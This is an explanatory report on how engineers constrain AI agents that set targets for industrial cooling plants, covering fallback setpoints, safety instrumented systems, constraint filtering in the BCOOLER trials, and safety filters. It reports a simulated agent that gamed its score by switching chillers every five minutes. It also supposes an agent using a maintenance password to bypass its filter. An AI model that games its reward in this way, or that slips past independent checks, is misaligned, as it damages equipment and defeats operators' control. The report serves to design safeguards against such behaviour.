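# Safety limits and fallback setpoints for AI-controlled industrial systems

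## How an AI agent is connected to an industrial plant

Chiller systems, refineries and water works run on automatic controllers, most of which follow rules that engineers wrote. Over roughly the past decade, some operators have added a machine-learning system, called the agent, on top of those rules, usually to save energy. The agent reads the plant's sensors and proposes target values or on/off commands for the equipment, such as how cold the water leaving a chiller should be or how many pumps should run.

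An agent can propose a harmful action or stop proposing actions altogether. Engineers therefore limit what it may choose and provide a fallback that takes over when the plant does not use the agent's action. The fallback can be a stored value, another controller, a person or a shutdown procedure. How well the limits and the fallback work depends a good deal on where the agent is placed among the plant's existing controls.

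### From a sensor reading to the equipment

The basic unit of plant control is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a 2023 guide to operational technology (the computers and devices that run physical processes). A sensor measures a physical property. A controller uses the measurement and a target value, called the setpoint, to work out a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. In home heating, for example, someone sets the thermostat to 20 °C, and it switches the boiler on and off to hold that temperature.

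The agent's place is that of the person picking 20 °C. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent called BCOOLER, which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tried out on the chiller plants of a university and a large mixed-use building. One command took this route:

1. Every five minutes the agent received a fresh set of temperatures, flow rates and equipment states. The team had picked 50 measurements out of the 176 available.
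2. The agent had about a minute to decide. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, threw out those that broke a limit or that its model predicted would break one, and chose from the rest.
3. It sent 12 values. Some were setpoints, such as a chilled-water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 and 11.1 °C), and some were counts, such as the number of cooling towers to run.
4. The building management system, which is the ordinary automation of a large building, ran its own safety checks and could alter the action before passing it on.
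5. Each chiller's own controller then worked to bring its water to the target temperature.
6. The next measurements showed the result, and the cycle began again.

Apart from switching equipment on and off, the agent never operates a machine directly.

### Control layers, and why agents choose setpoints

Engineers often sort plant controls into the numbered levels of the Purdue model, which the US and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) use in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology. Level 0 contains the field devices, the sensors and actuators that measure and act on the process. Level 1 contains the local controllers, typically small industrial computers that each regulate one process or production line. Level 2 systems supervise a single line, and Level 3 systems supervise the whole site. Business networks sit above Level 3.

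Computers were sending setpoints to plant controllers long before anyone proposed an AI agent. In the distributed control systems that NIST describes, common in refineries and power stations, a supervisory computer sends setpoints to field controllers, which drive the actuators using feedback from their own sensors. At the two BCOOLER sites, a rule-based program called the "sequence of operations" chose the setpoints and decided when to switch equipment on and off before the agent was introduced. Such a program is the incumbent controller, meaning the automation that ran the plant before the agent and usually stays installed.

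The most obvious reason to leave direct control of the equipment to simpler loops is speed. According to NIST, control loops repeat on cycles ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A local loop can hold water pressure steady when a valve opens somewhere in the building, but an agent that takes a minute to choose a command and issues one every five minutes cannot. If the agent runs in a remote data centre, the network adds more delay.

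Setpoints are also easy to check. A chilled-water temperature is one number in units every operator knows, so an engineer can write down a permitted range and a very simple program can enforce it. If the agent drops out, the local loops keep holding the last target they received. The arrangement has one large gap, which is that a local controller corrects disturbances but cannot detect a bad target, so it will drive the plant to whatever target it receives.

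The agents in this report work at the supervisory level, but some AI runs lower down. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention local controllers that use small pre-trained models for jobs such as spotting anomalies or balancing loads.

### A cooling loop for the arithmetic

The timing problems are easier to see with numbers, so the example here is an invented plant, a chilled-water loop that removes heat from a building full of machines.

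| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Heat needed to warm the loop by 1 °C | 50 kWh |
| Heat load from the machines | 1,000 kW, constant |
| Safety limit | water at or below 10 °C |
| Cooling now | 1,000 kW |
| Maximum cooling | 1,200 kW |
| Delay when cooling is reduced | none |
| Delay when cooling is increased | 10 minutes, at the old output until then |
| Time between decisions | 5 minutes |

For simplicity the agent's setpoint is the cooling output itself, in kilowatts. The loop's temperature then changes at a rate of

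(heat load − cooling) ÷ 50 kWh per °C.

At 1,000 kW of cooling, the two terms cancel and the temperature holds steady. If the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW to save electricity, the temperature rises by (1,000 − 800) ÷ 50 = 4 °C an hour, or a third of a degree between decisions. At its full output of 1,200 kW, the cooling lowers the loop's temperature by 4 °C an hour.

A cut takes effect immediately, but an order to reverse it has no effect for two decision intervals. At 800 kW, the loop warms by another 0.67 °C in that time. This asymmetry is enough to cause trouble even without the changing loads and weather of a real plant.

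### Four ways a decision can fail

Suppose the loop is at 9.9 °C and the agent requests 800 kW. The water rises above 10 °C after 90 seconds, well before the next decision, and no extra cooling can arrive in time. This unsafe action must be caught before it reaches the equipment. A component that does this is called a safety filter. It sits outside the agent and passes, corrects or replaces each proposed action. In the BCOOLER trials, the building management system served as the safety filter. A violation beyond a set tolerance also automatically ended AI control.

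A crashed program or a dead network link causes a different failure, in which no action arrives. Checks on proposed actions can't catch this, so the plant has to detect that a command is missing. The urgency depends on the last command. After a command of 1,000 kW, the example loop can stay at its present temperature as long as the load is constant, but after 800 kW it warms by 4 °C an hour until something else takes control.

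Even when the agent is running and the link is up, its limits can together rule out every action. For example, one rule might require at least 1,100 kW of cooling whenever the loop is above 9.5 °C, while another caps cooling at 1,050 kW to hold down the electricity bill. No action would then be permitted at 9.6 °C. Luo and colleagues found that in some cycles, filtering left their agent no actions to choose from. The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future measurements, and the facility managers had never before had to state such rules so rigorously.

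The BCOOLER system returned control to the sequence of operations when the list of options was empty or a software bug had stopped the agent from producing an action. That seems right as an immediate response, but the two problems need different repairs. A programmer has to fix a bug, whereas if conflicting limits left no options, the people who wrote the limits have to decide which ones they meant. An operator who records both problems as "agent unavailable" will look for a software fault even when the limits are the cause.

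The last case is the hardest. If the thermometer is stuck at 9 °C while the water is at 9.9 °C, the plant's true state is unknown, and people may not notice. A command of 800 kW looks harmless for the next few minutes, and any check that uses the same reading will pass it. In data from their buildings, Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically implausible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, but engineers found others only by watching the agent closely or noticing that the plant had removed it from control. Handing over to the incumbent controller solves the problem of a bad agent but may not solve a sensor fault, because the incumbent may be reading the same thermometer.

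### The safety instrumented system

Where a failure could kill people or cause serious pollution, plants add a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the ordinary control described so far. It has its own sensors, decision-making unit (the "logic solver") and final elements, such as shut-off valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. A building's chiller plant may well not have one.

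Such a system does nothing visible for most of its life. An older edition of IEC 61511, the international electrical standards body's standard for the process industries, defines the usual arrangement (IEC, 2003). The safety function acts only on demand, so a dangerous fault in it leads to a hazard only if the process or its ordinary control also fails.

The safety system should be independent of the control system because an accident then requires two separate failures. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lets a company claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for ordinary control, or about one in 11 years. If, for illustration, the safety system fails to respond to one demand in 100 and the two systems' failures are unrelated, both fail together about once in 1,100 years. If the two systems instead share a sensor that causes a tenth of the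 dangerous control failures, each of those sensor failures gives the controller a false reading and also keeps the safety system from detecting the danger. Accidents then happen about once a century.

Engineers call this a common cause failure. Shared sensors are the most obvious source, but HSE also lists shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel. Where systems share any of these, HSE expects the plant's designers to define how they will keep the systems independent.

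The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group on functional safety, gives five reasons for separating the safety system from the ordinary controls. The first is to avoid shared failures. The others are freedom to change the ordinary controls, easier validation of the safety system, better security and less analysis overall. The freedom to make changes matters more than usual with a learning agent. Ordinary controls already change far more often than safety systems do, and BCOOLER's developers retrained its model every day. Revalidating a safety system at that pace seems impractical. For security, revisions to control functions or data must not affect the safety system, so an agent should have no means of writing to it.

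Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. The oldest designs have an air gap, with no connection between the two. Others add a simple data link, put both systems on one network but keep separate logic solvers, or run both on the same logic solver. The 61508 Association found that networked designs were becoming more common and single-solver designs were still rare, and it warned that cyber-security risk grows with integration. That warning is more pressing when the AI agent has a cloud connection.

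A fallback setpoint is a target value that engineers store in advance for use when the agent's action is unavailable or unacceptable. For the example loop, 1,200 kW would be a natural choice. That value reaches the chillers through the same local controller, and on the same power supply, as the agent's setpoints, so it has no effect if a pump has seized or the controller has frozen. HSE tells assessors to treat control system failure as part of the sequence that starts a hazard, and to give the control system no credit for reducing risk. The same applies to a fallback setpoint, because it is part of the control system.

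What "safe" means depends on the plant. IEC notes that some safe states last only as long as something continuously controls the process. This is true of the cooling loop, because if the chillers are switched off under full load, the water warms by 20 °C an hour. A protective system for this plant would have to shut down the machines that produce the heat, which no cooling setpoint can do.

Fallbacks are still needed. An emergency shutdown is expensive, and HSE wants control system failures to place demands on the safety system no more often than its designers expected. Agents add new ways for control to fail. A working fallback handles most of these failures early, and the safety system handles the rest.

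### Google's data-centre cooling system

Google's 2018 data centre cooling system combines these parts. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is the company's own account of the system, posted on DeepMind's site, and cites no outside audit. From 2016, Google had used an AI system that only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand. The operators found this too laborious and asked for more automation.

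In the newer system, a cloud-based agent reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the agent selects the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety constraints. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before implementing them. Making the final check on site is sensible because it does not depend on the cloud system having accurate information about local conditions.

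Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints;
- automatic failover to a "neutral state" after a violation;
- smooth transfer during failover, to prevent sudden changes;
- two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site;
- constant communication between the cloud agent and the plant;
- uncertainty estimation, which removes actions in which the agent has low confidence;
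- conventional rules and heuristics as a backup;
- human override, which supersedes any AI action.

Most of the eight mechanisms on the list deal with unsafe actions. Constant communication and the backup rules apply when the agent goes silent, although the post gives no time limit after which silence counts as failure. The list covers neither conflicting limits nor faulty sensors, and BCOOLER, which used a similar core algorithm, later ran into both. Gamble and Gao also don't explain what the neutral state is, which matters because switching a cooling plant off is dangerous. All eight mechanisms are part of ordinary control or are carried out by its operators, and none is a safety instrumented system.

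The operators could exit AI control at any time, and the plant would then return to its on-site rules. Google also deliberately restricted the agent to a narrow operating range and accepted that this would reduce energy savings. It still reported average savings of around 30 percent.

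## How limits on the agent's actions are written and applied

The simplest kind of limit is a range with a lowest and a highest permitted value for each setpoint. Google set a narrow operating range for its agent, which Gamble and Gao planned to widen as the technology matured. Operators can widen a range in stages as they come to trust an agent more. But a command within its range can still be too large a change from the previous one or inconsistent with the other commands sent with it, so plants also need several other kinds of limit.

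### Kinds of limit

At one BCOOLER site, each of the agent's 12 actions had a range. For example, the agent could run one to three cooling towers and set the flow of condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to those towers, between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute.

Luo and colleagues gave each continuous setting a step size and let the agent change the setting only by whole multiples of it, because the equipment could not follow finer adjustments. They also limited how much a setting could change in a single decision.

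A limit on how much the agent can change a setpoint in one decision also limits the rate of change, but that rate depends on the time between decisions. A limit of 1 °F per decision allows 12 °F an hour if the agent decides every five minutes, and 60 °F an hour if someone later shortens the interval to one minute. An engineer who cares about the rate should therefore write the limit per hour.

Rate limits can also delay the recovery of cooling. Suppose cooling in the example loop stands at 800 kW, the agent has to bring it back to 1,000 kW, and each command takes ten minutes to take effect. If one command can restore the full amount, the water warms by 0.67 °C during the delay and then holds steady. If the agent may add only 50 kW per decision, cooling reaches 1,000 kW after 25 minutes and the water warms by 1.17 °C. A sensible rate limit for this plant would apply only to cuts in cooling.

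Minimum running times protect machines from frequent starts. Each start uses extra energy and adds wear, so operators should switch a chiller only every few hours, according to Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a simulation study of chiller plants. The BCOOLER team allowed a switch at most once every two hours. This limit makes it much harder to decide whether to switch a chiller off, because the decision depends on whether the remaining chillers can carry the load for the next two hours. The agent's other settings required looking only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The team eventually used hand-written rules instead of the learned model to set the number of chillers.

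Some limits apply to several devices at once. The agent could choose zero to three chillers for ordinary cooling and zero to three for free cooling, a mode that uses cold outdoor air and keeps the compressors off. Zero is allowed for each mode, but if the agent chooses zero for both, nothing cools the building. Only a joint limit, such as "at least one chiller in total", excludes that combination. Similarly, if each condenser pump could deliver at most 1,800 gallons a minute (an invented figure), two pumps and a total flow of 4,000 gallons a minute might each be within range, but the combination would be physically impossible because two pumps could deliver only 3,600.

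The limits have to change with the operating mode. Running no mechanical chillers is normal in free cooling, but on a hot afternoon, when the plant relies on mechanical cooling, it means no cooling. BCOOLER always produced values for both modes, and the plant ignored the ones that didn't apply.

Limits can also vary continuously with conditions. Luo and colleagues print one of theirs:

t ≤ min( h₃, 3 + max( h₁, min( l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁) ÷ (h₂ − l₂) × (o − l₂) ) ) )

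Here t is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are further measurements or values that the facility manager chose. Suppose, for illustration, that o is the outdoor temperature, l₁ is 48 °F, h₁ is 42, l₂ is 50, h₂ is 80 and h₃ is 50. The inner part of the formula falls in a straight line from 48 °F when it is 50 °F outside to 42 °F when it is 80 °F outside. The formula then adds 3 and caps the result at 50. The water may therefore reach 50 °F when the outdoor temperature is 50 °F, 48 °F when it is 65 °F, and 45 °F when it is 80 °F.

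### Operating limits, alarms and trips

The agent's limits are the innermost of several sets. In the United States, plants that handle hazardous chemicals must document "safe upper and lower limits" for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, under a rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. These safe limits mark what the design can withstand. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article by two safety consultants in Chemical Processing, explains that inspectors also expect operating limits, which mark where normal running ends. A process outside its operating limits may be heading for an upset. In the article's example, a process normally runs between 100 and 120 °C. If it leaves that range, operators or the control system try to bring it back before it reaches the safe limit, beyond which there may be no margin.

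Alarms and trips act between the two. A trip is an automatic shutdown, usually by the safety instrumented system. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) puts the high alarm first, then the trip set point, then the design limit, and requires the trip to act before the process reaches the design limit.

The gap between the upper and lower limits should depend on how fast conditions in the plant can change. If the agent in the example loop is allowed to set cooling anywhere from 800 to 1,200 kW, and the heat load is constant, the water can't warm faster than 4 °C an hour.

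| Limit | Water temperature | Time to the next limit at 4 °C an hour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's operating limit | 8.4 °C | 6 minutes | the agent rejects actions predicted to exceed it |
| Alarm | 8.8 °C | 15 minutes | an operator orders more cooling |
| Trip | 9.8 °C | 3 minutes | the safety system shuts down the machines |
| Safety limit | 10.0 °C | | |

In the 15 minutes after the alarm, the operator has five minutes to respond and the equipment has ten minutes to deliver the extra cooling. If the alarm were set at 9.5 °C, the loop would trip four and a half minutes later, before any extra cooling could arrive.

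In their audits, the consultants often found a single set of limits instead of two, or alarm settings that staff treated as safe limits even though they had been chosen for product quality. The consultants give no counts. This confusion does more damage when an agent uses the numbers, because an optimiser tends to run right up to whatever limit saves energy. Luo and colleagues saw BCOOLER raise the supply water temperature to its 45 °F limit. A human operator may try to stay away from an alarm setting, but an agent given the same number as its operating limit may hold the plant there all day.

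### Which limits a program can guarantee

BCOOLER has 59 action constraints, which limit its commands, and 24 observation constraints, which limit future measurements. A typical action constraint caps a certain chiller's setpoint at 42 °F. If the agent considers 43 °F, a program can reject it by comparing the two numbers, without modeling how a chiller works. Luo and colleagues required the action constraints to hold without exception.

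Limits on the agent's actions guarantee only that the setpoint sent to the equipment is within the allowed range. A chiller with a setpoint of 42 °F may still deliver water at 44 °F if it lacks the capacity for a hot day.

An observation constraint might require a certain thermometer to read at most 45 °F throughout the coming period. A program can only predict whether this limit will be met, because the readings will depend on the weather, how many people enter the building, and earlier commands that are still taking effect in the plant. The facility managers accepted this uncertainty and tolerated small violations of the observation constraints.

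Sometimes an engineer can replace a limit on a measurement with a stricter limit on commands. In the example loop, the rule "never request less than 1,000 kW when the water is above 9 °C" involves only a command and a present reading. Together with the 800 kW minimum, it keeps the water at or below 10 °C. In the worst case, the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW at exactly 9 °C. It can order more cooling five minutes later, which arrives ten minutes after that, and the water warms by one degree in those 15 minutes. This works only because the heat load is constant and the thermometer is right. The rule also forbids some harmless cuts, such as two minutes at 990 kW. For a plant with 24 limited measurements, changing weather and 12 interacting commands, rules strict enough to cover every case might leave the agent little to optimise, which would make prediction the practical choice.

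### How BCOOLER chose an action

Every five minutes, the BCOOLER program built a list of candidate actions. Seven of the 12 settings in each action were continuous. Even with only four values for each, these seven give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and the five on/off counts multiply that by 432, for about seven million in all. Luo and colleagues estimated about ten million. To shorten the search, the program built candidates one setting at a time and dropped any value that broke an action constraint before moving to the next setting. This usually left about 100,000 candidates, and if there were more, the program kept a random selection. It sampled most densely near the current settings to allow fine adjustments, and included a few larger moves.

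Ten neural networks then predicted the effects of each candidate. Each network received 62 numbers (50 measurements and the 12 proposed settings) and returned 25 predictions. One was energy use. The other 24 corresponded to the observation constraints, and each was the highest or lowest value the constrained sensor would reach in the next 15 minutes.

For each candidate and each constraint, the program thus had ten predictions. It took their mean μ and their standard deviation σ, a measure of how far the networks disagreed, and for an upper limit u it kept the candidate only if

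μ + α × σ ≤ u.

The number α sets how much weight the test gives to disagreement among the networks, and the team used α = 1. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the networks' mean prediction for the peak water temperature is 44.6 °F. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.3 °F, the test value is 44.9 °F and the candidate passes. If it is 0.5 °F, the test value is 45.1 °F and the program discards the candidate. Networks tend to disagree most about situations that were rare in their training data, so the test keeps the agent further from its limits in unfamiliar conditions.

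A larger α would make control more cautious but save less energy. At α = 2, even the candidate with a deviation of 0.3 would fail, at 45.2. As a rough guide, if the real errors followed a bell curve with the same spread as the networks' disagreement, a candidate that only just passed at α = 1 would break the limit about one time in six. That rate seems acceptable for a comfort limit with some tolerance, but it would be far too high for a limit that protects lives, which is one reason to leave such limits to a separate safety system.

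From the candidates that passed every test, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding α × σ to that prediction as well. In 5 percent of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explored by subtracting α × σ instead and picking at random, with lower scores more likely to be picked. For example, if one candidate has predicted use of 300 units and an α × σ of 5, and another has predicted use of 305 and an α × σ of 20, their scores in a normal decision are 305 and 325, and the program picks the first. In an exploring decision the scores are 295 and 285, so it is more likely to pick the second, which would give the networks more to learn from. The constraint test stayed just as strict during exploration, so uncertainty still counted against a candidate on safety.

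### When all ten networks share an error

The standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree, so the test can miss an error they share. If the water will peak at 46 °F but all ten networks predict about 44.6 °F, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the test value at α = 1 is 44.7 °F and the candidate action passes the 45 °F limit. Rejecting it would require an α above 4, which is higher than any ordinary choice and would also make the program reject many good actions.

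BCOOLER's ten networks could easily share errors because they had the same architecture and learned from the same data. They differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the examples. These differences are enough to reveal where data is scarce, because networks with different starting weights make different predictions there, but they do little to reveal errors caused by misleading data.

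During BCOOLER's development, the prediction networks often ignored the proposed action completely. The historical data came from the incumbent controller, whose fixed rules had kept many settings the same throughout, so the networks could predict the future well from the state of the plant alone. A network that ignores the action gives every candidate the same prediction, so the constraint test either passes all of them or fails all of them. The ordinary accuracy score did not reveal the fault. The team found it by testing how predictions changed with each action. They fixed it by choosing each network's inputs by hand and, for some relationships, by training only on data from BCOOLER's own exploration, even though they had ten times as much data from the incumbent.

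In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a model in simulation to predict how actions would affect a quantity subject to a safety limit. They compared training data that used a new random action at every step with data that repeated one random action throughout each trial. The repetitive data gave more accurate predictions but worse protection, so varied data matters more for a safety check than a low prediction error.

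Searching through 100,000 candidates makes errors shared by the networks more dangerous. Warmer water usually takes less energy, so when the networks wrongly predict that a candidate will keep the water cool enough, they will often also predict that it uses little energy. The program selects the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use among those that pass the test, so it may well select an unsafe one even if very few pass.

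One remedy is to build some physics into the models. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes monotonicity constraints, which force a model's predictions to move in a known direction when an input changes. For example, more coolant flow or a greater heat load should never reduce the predicted cooling power. These constraints remove errors of direction but not of size, so a network could correctly predict warmer water and still predict 44.6 °F when the true temperature is 46 °F.

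A different kind of model can also check the prediction. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluate candidate control policies in a digital twin, a computer model of the plant that combines physical equations with learned parts. An error caused by gaps in the operating data is less likely to appear in the equations too. The twin isn't fully independent, though, because the plant's sensors continually update it, and a bad reading can corrupt both models. In case studies on a data centre's cooling system, Zhang and colleagues report energy savings of up to 4.09 percent with no breach of the service limits. These results are for the whole framework, so they don't show how many unsafe policies the twin caught.

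### How limits go wrong

Limits on an agent work only if someone has written the right ones. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but had great difficulty listing every unacceptable situation beforehand. The existing control system's rules would never have switched a chiller every five minutes, so nobody had a reason to write a limit against it. An agent that doesn't follow those rules will try anything the listed limits don't forbid.

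Lists of limits often miss hazards, even in plants whose hazards are well known. Chemical Processing's consultants describe limits tables that omit critical variables, such as reactor temperature, often because the people who drew up the table never looked at the plant's hazard analysis. That analysis lists the deviations that could cause an accident and the alarms, interlocks and relief valves that guard against them. The consultants' remedy, which also suits agents, is to check the table against the analysis. If the analysis mentions a high-flow alarm, for example, the table should contain a limit on flow.

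The BCOOLER team found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. If the upper limit on water temperature is 45 °F and the thermometer reports in Celsius, water at 12 °C (nearly 54 °F) will pass, as will any water the plant could produce. If the limit is 7 °C and the thermometer reports in Fahrenheit, every action fails. People will notice the second mistake within minutes, but the first can stay hidden until the water is too warm, so it is worth checking before operation that each limit can reject an action.

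#### No permitted action

When the 83 constraints left BCOOLER with no action to choose from, the engineers found the ones that conflicted and worked out with Trane and the facility managers which of those were necessary.

The stage at which the list of candidates became empty helps identify the cause. If no candidate satisfies the action constraints, the written limits contradict each other, and the networks are not the cause. Such a conflict can be seasonal. For example, the weather-dependent limit above falls to 45 °F in hot weather, so a second rule requiring at least 46 °F at the same sensor would conflict with it only then.

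If the list empties only after the networks have made their predictions, the limits may conflict, the networks may disagree so much that the margin rules out every action, or the plant may already be outside its limit. If the water is at 46 °F and the limit is 45 °F, for example, no action can meet a constraint on the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes. With accurate predictions, the test would reject every action, including the one that cools the water fastest. This leaves the agent with no action to take when the plant most needs a good decision, so something outside the test has to make that decision.

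*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule. The controller estimates the risk of each action, keeps those below a threshold and, if none qualifies, takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. That would work well for a plant that is slightly too warm, because the least risky action is probably strong cooling. It works poorly when limits contradict each other, because the agent keeps running and nobody learns that the limits need correcting. It also relies on the same predictions that ruled out every action. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on simulated patients who need insulin and on simulated navigation tasks, neither of which has an existing controller to fall back on. Where a plant has one, its operators can reasonably choose to return control to it instead.

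#### Limits that are too tight

An overly tight limit is hard to notice because the agent can still act and only saves less energy. The BCOOLER team regularly compared the agent's decisions with those of the existing controller. Several times, the existing controller took an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. In one trial, both controllers broke some of the observation constraints at similar rates. The engineers and Trane then relaxed limits that they judged too strict.

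This comparison takes little effort, and any plant with an existing controller can make it. The controller's record shows which actions operators have tolerated, but those actions aren't necessarily safe, because a plant may have run outside a sound limit for years without an accident. Chemical Processing's consultants describe a table that lists 100 psi as a vessel's safe pressure while the relief valve opens at 150 psi. They recommend discussing the difference, since either number could be wrong.

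### Hard limits and penalties

BCOOLER used hard limits, discarding any action that failed a test, however much energy the action would have saved. The alternative is a penalty, which lowers the agent's score when the plant crosses a limit, so the agent has to learn to avoid crossing it.

An agent that loses points for breaking a limit may still break it if it gains more points by doing so. Suppose an agent on the example loop earns one point for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it saves and loses 100 points per hour for each degree Celsius that the water is too warm. It loses 50 points if the water is half a degree too warm for an hour, so if that saves 60 kWh, it scores higher by breaking the limit. Designers can raise the penalty, but the right value is hard to choose. Luo and colleagues found it very difficult to settle on specific penalty values, and tuning a score to balance their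 83 constraints against energy would have been laborious. This was one of their reasons for searching through candidates instead.

Dalal and colleagues compared penalties with hard limits in four simulated tasks, in which an agent moved a ball or a spaceship inside a bounded area. To test penalties, they deducted points whenever the object came near a boundary, and tried six distances at which the deduction began. Every distance led to violations, and the best one differed from task to task with no clear pattern. To test hard limits, they added a separate component that made the smallest change to each action that a fitted model predicted would keep the object within the boundary. Agents with this component committed no violations in any of ten training runs on each task, and they also learned faster.

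The zero violations that Dalal and colleagues reported came after they had trained the component on 1,000 trials of random actions per task, some of which ended when the object hit a boundary. They also set the component's boundary inside the real one, which left the object room to stop. Operators of a cooling plant could do the same by giving the agent a lower temperature limit than their own. The method also assumes that only one limit is close at any time, which is reasonable for a ball near a wall but much less so for a chiller plant with dozens of constraints. Still, an agent that learns purely from penalties has to cross a limit repeatedly before it learns to stay inside, which is an argument against penalties in any setting.

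Wong and colleagues simulated a plant with two chillers and scored the agent on temperature, energy use, the number of chillers running and how evenly it shared the work between them. One agent learned to switch the chillers on and off every five minutes, which evened out their use almost immediately. It scored higher than the agent the researchers preferred, but its switching would have damaged real chillers. Adding a penalty for frequent switching made it hard for the agents to learn anything useful. A better design used two agents. One chose which chillers to run and kept that choice for between five minutes and four hours, while the other adjusted temperatures. This design used 10 percent less energy than the rapid switcher, but it still allowed a switch after five minutes, which BCOOLER's two-hour rule would have prevented without any training.

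Designers can make penalties behave more like hard limits by ranking them. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian university's chillers, the agent receives a large negative score until it satisfies each hard constraint in a fixed order of seriousness. Energy use comes last, so a lower electricity bill can't offset a serious violation. Frequent switching carries only a mild penalty. The ranking shapes what the agent learns but doesn't block a bad action once the agent is running, so the agent may still propose one in conditions that the training never covered.

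Penalties can work well where limits are a matter of degree. With a 45 °F maximum, a hard test treats 45.1 °F for a minute and 50 °F for an afternoon as equally forbidden, and 44.9 °F as fine. A penalty can distinguish a slight excess from a serious one, which matches how the BCOOLER managers regarded their observation constraints. Penalties also never leave the agent without an action. They can teach the agent to stay well away from a limit, whereas a test with a 15-minute horizon has no effect until a violation is predicted within 15 minutes. A hard test on future measurements is also less strict than it sounds, because it depends on how accurate the predictions are.

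There is little reason to use penalties for limits on commands. A program can easily enforce a range or a two-hour minimum exactly, and a penalty would only make the result less certain. For limits on future measurements, the choice between a penalty and strict enforcement is less clear, and a designer can use both. Liu and colleagues penalise risky actions while the agent learns and filter them out when it acts. In simulated adults with diabetes, their controller kept blood sugar in the target range 82 percent of the time, more than any method they compared it with. Two of the other methods led to less time with blood sugar too low but much more time with it too high. Even with both a penalty and a filter, someone had to decide how to weigh the harm of low blood sugar against that of high blood sugar.

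## How an independent check passes, corrects or replaces an action

BCOOLER's own screening could miss errors that its networks shared. A safety filter is a separate program that uses the proposed action and the latest measurements, so it won't necessarily make the same errors as the agent.

### Why the check sits outside the agent

A large neural network is very hard to prove safe, and retraining it would invalidate any proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues argue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that engineers can prove the filter safe instead of the agent. The filter can be much simpler than the agent because it doesn't pursue a goal such as saving energy. Its proof holds whatever the agent proposes, so engineers can retrain or replace the agent without redoing the proof, which matters a lot for an agent like BCOOLER, whose model changed every day.

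The controller that a filter checks can also be a person. In 2014, F-16 fighter jets began to carry a filter designed to keep them from hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The filter, which needed data on the aircraft's path but none on the pilot, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

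This depends on the filter being the only route to the equipment. If the agent also has a maintenance password that lets it write setpoints directly, the proof guarantees little. The proof also covers only the limits written into the filter. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present filtering as added protection and still expect engineers to have some confidence in the controller behind it.

### Rejection, clipping, projection and replacement

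Suppose an agent sets two quantities, x and y. Each must be between 0 and 10, and x + y must not exceed 12 because both draw on the same supply. The agent proposes (11, 9). A filter can respond in four ways.

| Method | What the filter sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | nothing | the equipment keeps its last command |
| Clipping | (10, 9) | forbidden, because the total is 19 |
| Projection | (7, 5) | permitted, because the total is 12 |
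| Replacement | a stored action, such as (4, 4) | permitted, if someone checked it beforehand |

Rejecting an action can be unsafe because the plant continues under its previous command. If the last command to the example loop was 800 kW, rejecting the next one leaves the water warming by 4 °C an hour. A filter that rejects actions therefore needs a rule for what to do after a rejection.

Clipping checks each value separately and moves any that is out of range to the nearest end of its range. It takes one line of code and works well when the limits are independent, as with the physical range of a valve. In the example, it lowers x from 11 to 10 and leaves y unchanged, without checking the total. It would also let an agent at the BCOOLER site turn off every chiller in both cooling modes, because it doesn't check combinations of values.

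Projection finds the permitted action closest to the proposal. The proposed total of 20 is 8 too high, and the shortest way back to the line x + y = 12 is to subtract the same amount from both values. Subtracting 4 from each gives (7, 5), which also lies within both ranges. The component that Dalal and colleagues added to their simulated agents worked this way.

Which permitted action is closest depends on how the engineer measures distance, which is awkward when one value is in degrees and another in gallons a minute. If a change in y counts twice as much as the same change in x, the nearest permitted action becomes (4.6, 7.4). The nearest action may also be a poor one, because the agent chose its values to work together and the filter changes them without accounting for energy use. Whenever projection changes an action, the result lies on the edge of the permitted region, with no margin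 for error.

Replacement uses a stored action or another controller instead of the agent's proposal. Engineers can study that substitute thoroughly in advance, which is an advantage over a corrected action that nobody has seen before. The disadvantage is that the system discards the agent's entire proposal even when it exceeds a limit only slightly.

All four methods require knowing which commands are permitted. For a limit on water temperature, whether a command is permitted depends on what the plant does next and on whether anyone can still correct it.

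### Recoverable states

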